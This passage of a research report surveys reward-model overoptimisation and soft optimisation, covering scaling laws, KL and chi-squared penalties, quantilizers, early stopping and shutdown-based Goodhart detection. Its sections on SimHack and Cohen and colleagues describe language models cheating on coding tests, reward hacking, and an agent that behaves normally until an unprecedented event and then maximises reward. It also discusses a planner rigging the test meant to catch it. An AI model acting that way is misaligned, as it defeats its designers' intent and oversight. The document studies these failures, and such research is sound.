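The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

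The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The formula for best-of-N is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

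Making the language model itself larger did not make overoptimisation worse. A model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Two of the findings count against relying on KL divergence. First, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did to reach the same proxy score, so a given number of nats does not indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Second, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

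The same pattern appears in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a well-known source of bias in such training, did not remove the decline.

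Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. They model true quality as a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove two ceilings on how much any method can improve the average answer:

- σ × √(2K), if the new system stays within K nats of the base model
- σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), if the data consist of M comparisons and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt

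Whichever ceiling is lower limits the gain. With a KL allowance of 2 nats, average quality can rise by at most two standard deviations, and with 8 nats by at most four. The data ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37 per cent. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because anything beyond that adds risk but little possible benefit.

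The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score closely followed the square root of that number's logarithm, as predicted, even when about a third of the labels were flipped at random. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.2 per cent for the square root of the logarithm.

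In all these experiments, the gold score comes from another model, so a mistake that the gold model and the proxy both make would look like success.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can become useless if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises.

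In the proof, a policy shifts a tiny amount of probability onto extreme scores. It can add c points to the average by raising the chance of scoring above some very large t to c/t. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how many times more likely those scores have become.

Suppose the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³. To raise its average score by 100 points using scores above a million, the policy must reach such scores once in 10,000 answers, whereas the base model reaches them once in 10¹⁸. That makes them 10¹⁴ times as likely. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁴ is about 32, so the penalty is 32/10,000, or about 0.003 nats. With a larger t, the same gain incurs an even smaller penalty. If the base probability fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, a gain of even one point would incur a penalty of nearly one nat, however large t was.

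If true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a small change can barely improve it. The proxy reward rises sharply, but average quality ends up no better than the base model's. Despite the name "catastrophic Goodhart", the theorem concerns wasted optimisation and does not imply a disaster. It also proves only that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how the training works.

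If errors instead have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores given by two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. For one of the reward models, the scores of random text were less clear, but still consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best they found were so improbable that using one in 1 per cent of answers would have moved the model more than 13 nats from its ordinary behaviour and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

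The heavy-tail theorem is therefore unlikely to explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that the answers the reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. Gans's output C is an example. The heavy-tail problem may still matter for other sources of reward, such as profit.

Clipping the reward at some maximum removes a heavy tail, but it can also remove information. A trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposes a smoother kind of clipping that turns the KL penalty into an approximate quantilizer. Outputs below a chosen threshold get much less reward than those well above it, which all get nearly the same reward and so keep their base proportions. With a threshold of 0.6 in Gans's example, this method would choose between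 A and C in those proportions and reach 0.88. The proposal describes an algorithm to build and test, and reports no results.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Another remedy replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average, over the new system's outputs, of how many times as likely each has become, minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example, extreme scores became 10¹⁴ times as likely and appeared in one of every 10,000 answers. The KL divergence for that change is 0.003 nats, but χ² is about ten billion.

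The solution changes accordingly. Huang and colleagues use half of χ² as the penalty, and the best distribution is then

P(x) = p(x) × max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's share now grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially.

| β | True acceptability with KL penalty | True acceptability with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
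| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The same β does not make the two penalties equally strong, so the rows do not compare them fairly. But the χ² results vary much less, so a bad choice of β would do less harm. If the bug gave C a score of 1.64, C's share would rise to 23 per cent under a χ² penalty with β = 0.1, compared with 99.9 per cent under KL. A χ² penalty still fails if it is weak enough. With the original scores, it selects C every time once β is below 0.0004.

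The guarantee behind χ² limits how much the reward model's errors can matter:

average error under the new system ≤ √((1 + χ²) × average squared error under the base distribution).

Developers can estimate the reward model's average squared error by testing it on ordinary answers. If this average is finite, a limit on χ² limits the error after optimisation, even when the errors have a heavy tail. Huang and colleagues used this to develop a sampling method whose guaranteed performance stays the same however many answers it draws. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of their method did not decline.

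Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend χ², but apply it to something different. Their definition of reward hacking is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy ordinarily produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system that optimises this proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does. The definition therefore excludes mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's, as well as rewards that have no connection to the goal.

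Suppose the correlation is r, and measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

In Gans's example, r is about 0.88. Always giving A raises the proxy by 0.97 standard deviations, and the term to subtract is 0.49. The formula therefore guarantees a true acceptability of at least 0.83, and the real figure is 0.9. Always giving C raises the proxy by more, 1.25 standard deviations, but the term to subtract is 3.35, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

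For systems that act over many steps, χ² in this formula compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Ordinary RLHF compares only the actions chosen in a given situation. This matters because small changes in behaviour can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step looked close to the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

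Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose proxy prioritised the price of insulin over health. In a small gridworld, a robot meant to water tomatoes could instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The chatbot setting used a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one.

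| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on situations | χ² on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

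The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. The table gives the better result where the researchers tried comparing situations both with and without the actions taken there. A chatbot's whole answer counts as a single action, so the two KL penalties are identical for chatbots.

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalising changes in the situations reached was clearly better than penalising changes in actions for glucose and the pandemic, where the penalty on actions barely improved on the base policy. The case for χ² over KL is weaker, because KL did better in the pandemic setting and the chatbot difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The table also makes all the penalties look better than they would in normal use, because it shows each at its best strength as judged by true reward, which designers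 normally can't see. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² and penalties on situations worked over a wider range of strengths, which would help designers who have to guess the strength.

### When the base model is only a guess about people

All these penalties keep a system close to its base model. But designers trust the people whose behaviour the model learned from, and the model is only an uncertain imitation of them.

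Training a model to imitate people penalises it heavily for treating something they do as impossible, but very little for giving a small probability to something they would never do. Suppose no trusted person would take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. A system can then make that action much more likely and still be a finite distance from the model, even though it is infinitely far from the people's behaviour.

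Cohen and colleagues show how an agent could exploit this. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could explain people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any such program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves exactly the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. Both make the same predictions about everything so far, so they can't be distinguished using existing data.

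If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. It incurs this penalty only once, however long it continues. Collecting more human data hardly helps. With more data, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The ideal imitator can't be built, and a real network might not hedge in the same way. Still, Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

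They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the base model, and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it used very little more. With 10 nats it did the same, but less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

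A distance of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably much further from real people than from the model. If the model falls silent in this way once in 22,000 conversations, a quantilizer that chose among whole conversations with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 220.

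The experiment shows that developers should count the total KL divergence over a conversation. When conversations were longer but had the same total allowance, the divergence per token was lower, yet the silence was at least as frequent. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, since the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

Cohen and colleagues' solution is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something, so a system that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to people. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. In theory these requests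 become rare.

Nobody had a practical way to build this imitator when it was proposed. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend using one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

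## How soft is soft enough: setting the limit from doubt about the objective

Quantilizers, KL penalties and best-of-N sampling each have a setting (q, β and N respectively) that determines how hard the system may optimise. Designers who have good reason to trust their proxy can let the system optimise harder, so it seems natural to derive the setting from their doubts about the objective. Some researchers have concluded instead that an agent that takes proper account of those doubts doesn't need a limit.

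### The Bayesian case against holding back

If an agent in Gans's example knew that answers with a proxy score of 0.64 are usually poor, it would give output A every time and do slightly better than the best quantilizer. Choosing at random can't help an agent with correct beliefs, because the average of several options is never better than the best of them.

Bayes' rule extends this to other cases. The agent starts with beliefs about how true values and errors vary. It uses them to work out the average true value of options with a given proxy score, and maximises that average instead of the score. If its beliefs are right, the option it chooses is on average as good as it expected, so the optimiser's curse disappears. Extremal failures also disappear, as long as the beliefs include how unreliable very high scores are.

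The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defends a version of this view in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). He describes a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. It gives the left-hand square a 50.1 per cent chance of being correct, and it will never learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, even though the right-hand square is almost as likely to be correct. Armstrong argues that this is less reckless than it looks. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square, but didn't yet know which square the robot would consider likelier, would still prefer a robot that stayed on the likelier square to one that wasted turns walking back and forth.

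Armstrong thinks such one-sided behaviour alarms people because they know their values have diminishing returns, which the example leaves out. If the nth turn on a square is worth 1/(1 + ln n), the thousandth turn is worth about an eighth of the first, and the robot keeps going back to both squares. Similarly, a maximiser that accounted for people wanting both friendship and fun would not give up all the fun for twice as much friendship.

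Armstrong concludes that Goodhart's law is not a major problem if four conditions hold. The agent must average over all the candidate objectives instead of adopting the most likely one. The candidates must include the right objective, and the agent must not give it an unfairly low probability. The candidates must use comparable scales, so that the agent doesn't favour whichever is easiest to satisfy. They must also account for any diminishing returns. He considers the second condition the hardest to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple explanations, and an accurate description of what people want would be complicated.

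### Beliefs about the objective are a proxy too

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The claim assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, but the world is far more complicated than any set of beliefs designers can write down. If each candidate objective is only roughly right, so is their weighted average. The average may withstand more optimisation than any single candidate, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

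An agent that averages over candidate objectives may ignore the right one even when it is among them. Suppose each candidate scores plans from 0 to 1, and the right one has a probability of 40 per cent. One plan scores 0.59 on every candidate. Another scores 0 on the right objective and 1 on all the others, so its probability-weighted average is 0.6. The agent chooses the second plan, which achieves nothing that people wanted. By Demski's rough calculation, the right objective needs a probability above one half before the agent is certain to take it into account at all.

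In the comments, Armstrong replied that losses would be limited if the right objective falls steeply whenever something important runs out. Demski agreed that some extra assumption is necessary, but preferred to assume that candidate objectives that fit the same evidence about human preferences should mostly agree, which makes it hard to satisfy some while completely failing others. However, they agree most about familiar plans, because the evidence comes from those. An agent searching for a higher average score therefore has a reason to try unfamiliar plans, where the candidates disagree and none has much support.

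Another commenter suggested that the agent could ask people whenever the candidates disagreed. This would prevent many mistakes, but questions take time and resources, and at some point people's answers would no longer distinguish between the remaining candidates. The agent would then optimise the average of those candidates as hard as it could, and Demski's objection would apply again.

Experience can also correct mistaken beliefs. If plans with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, an agent that checks its own record can lower its estimates of such plans. Demski thinks this kind of learning deals fairly well with the optimiser's curse. But it can't correct for scores the agent has hardly ever seen, which are the ones hard optimisation selects for.

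In 2023, Gillen and a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups spend a few months on a research project, worked through several examples of this problem. In one of them, the errors follow bell curves around zero, but some options have much noisier scores than others, and the agent can't tell which. The standard deviations of the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of about 3.3. If true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives the following averages:

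| Proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.24 |

A score of 2 is often fairly accurate, but a score of 10 almost always comes from a very noisy measurement and is weak evidence about the option. An agent with correct beliefs would therefore choose an option that scores about 2, no matter how many higher scores it found.

Now suppose the agent knows the average standard deviation but assumes that it is the same for every option. It expects a score of 10 to be worth 0.83 and a score of 2 to be worth 0.17, so it picks the option that scores 10. It gets 0.24 on average, when it could have had 0.60. Goodhart's law still applies, even though the agent knows that its proxy is noisy and uses Bayes' rule to correct for the noise.

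The team concluded that an agent that maximises expected value according to imperfect beliefs is still maximising a proxy. The agent could also have beliefs about how wrong its beliefs might be, but those would be imperfect too, and the team suspected that adding more levels of belief would not help.

The Bayesian argument is correct about an agent with the right beliefs, but it gives little guidance to designers who can't supply those beliefs. It helps them least with extreme options, where beliefs matter most. Demski's more practical lesson from quantilizers is that greater certainty about the objective justifies more optimisation, but never an unlimited amount.

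### Deriving the limit from measured error

In January 2023, Gillen proposed a procedure based on this lesson. It requires only that the agent's beliefs be accurate on average in ordinary situations, which is weaker than requiring them to be correct.

1. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions. For each policy, this gives a range of possible values between 0 and 1, some more likely than others.
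2. The designers choose a base distribution over policies, such as a model of what people do.
3. They draw policies from the base distribution, find out the true value of each, and measure the agent's surprise. This is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the agent gave to the true value. Standard statistical methods then provide a number B that the average surprise is unlikely to exceed.
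4. The agent considers other ways of choosing policies. If no policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, then

   average of (surprise + C) ≤ (B + C)/q,

   where C is a constant large enough to prevent negative values.
5. For each way of choosing, the agent looks at all the utility functions that satisfy this looser bound and finds the one that gives the lowest average value. It then adopts the way of choosing for which this lowest value is highest.

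Step 4 uses the same inequality as Taylor's ceiling on harm, with surprise in place of harm. As q falls, the agent can concentrate on policies that look better, but the bound loosens and allows worse utility functions. The best compromise depends on B, so the designers don't have to pick q by hand.

A simpler version makes the compromise easy to calculate. Suppose the designers know only that the proxy differs from the true value by at most k on average under the base distribution. The best choice is then always a quantilizer. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the error among those policies is at most k/q on average. The guaranteed value is therefore

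1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest when q = √(2k).

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Halving q requires a proxy four times as accurate. With k = 0.02, imitating the base distribution guarantees only 0.48, and always choosing the top policy guarantees nothing if that policy is rare enough.

With the measure of surprise, the best choice is often a quantilizer too, but sometimes it also leaves out the policies with the highest scores. This happens when the agent's estimates for those policies are very noisy. Suppose the agent rates one policy at 0.80, give or take 0.05, and another at 0.85, give or take 0.3. Relative to what the agent considers most likely, a true value of 0.70 for the first policy would be roughly as surprising as a true value of 0.25 for the second. A cautious agent therefore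 has a good reason to leave out the second policy. Average distance doesn't distinguish between the two policies in this way, because it counts an error of a given size the same for every policy.

Provable bounds on error are often loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error rate of a program for recognising handwritten digits at no more than about 16 per cent, when the actual rate is around 1.8 per cent. In the simpler version of the proposal, overestimating k by the same factor would make q about three times larger than it needs to be. The agent would then achieve less without being any less safe.

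The proposal answers much of Demski's objection. The bound holds even if the agent's beliefs about extreme policies are badly wrong, because it allows for errors that fall entirely on the policies the agent prefers. The agent also keeps the same distribution over utility functions throughout its use, so it can't become certain of its objective and then optimise without restraint.

The weak point is step 3, which requires the true value of each test policy. In practice people would have to supply these values, and their ratings are also a proxy. If the raters overlook a slow leak of private data, B will be small and the agent will optimise harder than it should. The method therefore suits tasks whose results people can check thoroughly, such as running a laboratory experiment, much better than tasks whose main effects appear years later or where people can't see them.

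Gillen has since noted that most of his writing before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views about how difficult alignment is. The proposal may therefore not reflect his present estimate of how far soft optimisation could go, but this doesn't affect the mathematics.

### Stopping before any nearby objective could suffer

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, base the limit on a different measure of doubt, the angle between the proxy reward and the true one. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes each policy a point, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies that lie further in that direction earn more. If the angle θ between two reward functions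 is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. As long as θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face and turns to slide along it. The proxy reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall. The true reward may also start to fall at each later turn, when the path meets a new face.

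Designers can't see the true reward, but they can see how far the path has turned away from the proxy. Call this angle α. A reward function that lies at an angle θ on the far side of the proxy starts to fall once α + θ exceeds 90°. The rule is to stop just before any reward function within θ of the proxy could start to fall, which is when

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain from moving straight towards the proxy.

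Training stops when the proxy reward's rate of increase falls below 17 per cent of its maximum for θ = 10°, 50 per cent for θ = 30° and 87 per cent for θ = 60°. If this rate never increases along the path, the stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path.

Karwowski and colleagues also give a formula for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, including those that training would never pass through. The formula is the distance a policy has moved in the direction of the proxy minus tan θ times the distance it has moved sideways. At θ = 45°, a step sideways cancels a step forward of the same length.

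Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in simulated grids, cliff walks, branching trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases without early stopping, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. That is a large loss when about four cases in five would have shown no fall anyway. The loss was smaller when θ was small, and they recommend the method for situations where avoiding a fall matters much more than performing well.

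In these simulations, the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate θ. Real designers would have to estimate an upper limit for θ. They lose performance if the limit is too high, but if it is too low, the outcome can be as bad as if they had never stopped.

In the comments on the team's blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic objection. He argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that stop working altogether in new circumstances, not proxies that are slightly inaccurate everywhere. For example, British officials who wanted fewer snakes paid a bounty for dead ones, and people responded by farming snakes. The number of dead snakes was then no longer even a rough measure of what the officials wanted.

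One of the researchers largely accepted this. The angle gives equal weight to all situations and actions, whereas people judge a proxy by the situations they usually see. Two reward functions can look almost identical in ordinary behaviour and still have a wide angle between them. For the snake bounty, θ would have had to be large enough to allow for snake farms that nobody had thought of, and the rule would then have stopped training almost immediately.

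Another commenter expected the same outcome in a video game where Mario earns points for moving right. At first, moving right also makes him more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that protected every objective that benefits from his first steps would have to protect the objective of falling into pits, and would stop the optimisation before he learned to jump over one. Someone replied, correctly, that a limit on θ excludes objectives so opposed to the proxy, but the rule then depends on having a believable limit.

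For early stopping, designers need to know how wrong the proxy could be across all possible behaviour. For Gillen's method, they need only the average error in ordinary behaviour, which they are much more likely to know. The method allows for ignorance about everything else by dividing that average by q.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand how much optimisation is too much. A trained system never satisfies its objective perfectly, because its training data, computing power and capacity are limited. The objective also differs from what its developers intended, and whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how often this gap is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* showed this for several types of error, and Thomas also found it in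 *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. Measuring the gap would require a mathematical description of what the developers intended, and they use a proxy because they don't have one.

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models. The argument for some limit is persuasive, but it also makes the limit hard to set, because developers who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a given margin is wide enough.

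However, designers can find a safe limit without finding the breaking point, just as an engineer can be confident that a bridge will carry ten tonnes without knowing what load would make it collapse. Gillen's guarantee works this way. It doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed, because all values lie between 0 and 1 and the bound on the average error already covers rare, large mistakes. Part of the objection still stands, because designers can't measure even the average error if they can't recognise what they intended when they see it. This isn't a problem for adding up a column of figures, but it is a serious one for an aim as broad as satisfying human preferences.

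Researchers can now predict when some failures will begin. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies language models that learn to write programs by reinforcement learning and can cheat on the tests that score their work. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers involve cheating. Its simulator tracks how likely the model is to answer each problem correctly, cheat, or do something else. The simulator learns from real training runs how each batch of answers changes these probabilities.

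Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would set in for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. The typical error was 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up had a larger error, 23.5 per cent. A model's initial rate of cheating did not reliably predict the onset, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it. The researchers also used the simulator to choose an order for the training problems that let training continue 96.6 per cent longer before hacking set in.

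This is evidence against the claim that breaking points are always unpredictable. But Deng and colleagues already knew about the loopholes, could detect cheating automatically, and had earlier runs in the same environment. Their predictions would not have included a form of cheating that their detector missed. By the time half the answers involve cheating, considerable harm may already have occurred, so a developer would want to stop well before the predicted onset.

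Developers can also watch for reward hacking during training and stop when it appears. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty, based on GPT-4's judgements of answers from a seven-billion-parameter model. Developers using this method don't have to predict when reward hacking will start, but the method also relies on recognising it.

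Gillen's later post, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), proposes a way to detect failures that nobody has described in advance. Machine learning researchers set aside some of their data to check whether a model has learned something general or merely fitted its training examples, and Gillen suggests doing the same with goals. The designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give the planner only some of these descriptions, and use the others to test its plan. For example, if the goal is to get hot coffee onto someone's desk in five minutes, the test could check that the plan involves no loud noises, normal use of electricity and the same number of people in the house afterwards. If the plan fails the test, it has probably exploited a gap in the goal, and the system shuts down.

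A commenter objected that this would also block clever solutions, because whether people call a surprising plan clever or cheating depends on whether they like the result. Gillen replied that a test made up only of things people really want doesn't penalise surprise itself. The distinction between what people want and what they expect is sound but easy to blur. His list also requires the planner to use the kitchen kettle, which probably reflects what people expect more than what they want.

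The larger difficulty is that a planner that knows about the test can treat it as another obstacle to get around. Gillen's remedy is to build the test into the agent's goal, which becomes to complete the task if the task description is sound and otherwise to shut down. He gives shutdown the higher value, so an agent that could rig the test would rig it in favour of shutting down. The scheme also requires the agent to produce its test plan without knowing that the plan is for a test. Gillen expects this to be feasible but has not demonstrated it.

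### Choosing the worst case

Almost any restraint is optimal against some worst case, as a commenter on Gillen's first post pointed out, so Gillen's method and early stopping should be judged by the worst case each assumes. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves, for a broad class of penalties, that maximising reward minus a penalty is equivalent to a game against an imaginary opponent. The agent picks a policy, and the opponent then changes the rewards, within limits that depend on the penalty, to make that policy score as badly as possible. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) contains a closely related result.

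The opponent's limits determine which errors a method guards against. For a single choice with a KL penalty, the opponent may lower the reward of each output x by an amount d(x), as long as the average of exp(d(x)/β) under the base distribution is at most 1. It can therefore lower the reward of an output with base probability p by at most β × ln(1/p). In the setting where quantilizers are optimal, the limit is instead that the average harm under the base distribution is at most k, so a single output with base probability p can do harm of up to k/p.

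| Base probability of the output | Largest error covered by a KL penalty with β = 0.1 | Largest harm covered by a quantilizer's guarantee with k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 10,000 |

The KL penalty is thus the right response if the proxy never overrates any output by much, even a very rare one. The quantilizer allows for nearly all the harm coming from a single rare option. This is why the KL penalty failed, and the quantilizer did not, when the bug raised output C's score by one point. With the bug, C's score exceeded its true acceptability by 1.24, while a penalty with β = 0.1 covers an excess of only 0.39.

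When designers do know the size of the errors, they can also use this calculation to set β. Without the bug, Gans's proxy overrates C by 0.24 and underrates the other two outputs. A KL penalty covers these errors if β is at least about 0.063. At that value, true acceptability is about 0.85, compared with 0.86 at the best possible β.

In practice, designers seldom have a complete list of the proxy's errors. They have usually tested it on ordinary outputs, which lets them estimate its average error but gives them almost no information about one-in-a-million outputs. This makes the quantilizer's worst case easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that unseen errors are small. But if rare outputs are in fact harmless, a quantilizer gives up the benefit of choosing the best of them, and the designers can't prove whether that caution was necessary.

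## Would a softly pursued target bring about what was meant?

A well-chosen limit controls how far a system strays from ordinary behaviour, but designers also want the system to get something done. Three tests help to judge whether a soft optimiser would serve them. The avoidance test is whether it stays clear of outcomes they would abhor, the achievement test is whether it reaches the objective they stated, and the intention test is whether it brings about what they meant by that objective.

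A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer mentions an AI that has to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If it wins by causing one, it passes on achievement and fails on avoidance. If it copies ordinary traders and breaks even, it fails on achievement and passes on avoidance. A school that drills examination technique can pass both tests, because scores really rise and nobody is horrified, yet the pupils learn no more than before. A teacher who drops the drilling might teach pupils more while their scores stay flat. That would achieve what the governors meant, even though they had asked for higher scores.

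Taylor and colleagues distinguish the research problem of choosing the right kind of objective from that of avoiding unintended consequences when the objective is somewhat wrong. Soft optimisation addresses the second problem, so it should do best at avoiding unintended consequences. How much it can also achieve depends on how common the intended result already is.

### Rare targets and rare harms

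A quantilizer can make an outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. This ceiling limits the intended result as much as it limits harm. The calculation below is original to this report and uses only that ceiling.

Suppose the intended result has a base probability of p, and the designers want it to happen with a probability of at least s. The ceiling allows this only if s ≤ p/q, so

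q ≤ p/s.

Now take a harm with a base probability of h, which the same ceiling holds to at most h/q. Since q can be no larger than p/s, the best available guarantee is

probability of harm ≤ h × s/p.

If the intended result occurs once in a million ordinary attempts and the designers want it half the time, q can be at most two in a million. The probability of a harm with a base probability of one in a billion then has a ceiling of 0.0005, or one in 2,000. For a harm as common as the intended result, the ceiling is 0.5. That ceiling adds no protection if the two can't happen together, because a system that succeeds half the time couldn't do the harm more than half the time anyway.

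So softness protects people when the intended result is much more likely than the harm in ordinary behaviour. Designers can't avoid this condition by accepting a lower success rate and trying more often. Cutting s from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the ceiling on harm per attempt tenfold, but each success then takes ten times as many attempts, so the guarantee still allows an average of h/p harms per success. More attempts would help only if people could inspect each plan before anyone carried it out and recognise the harmful ones.

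The actual risk is much smaller if the proxy objective ranks harmful options low. But then the protection comes from the proxy, and soft optimisation was meant to guard against harms the proxy misses.

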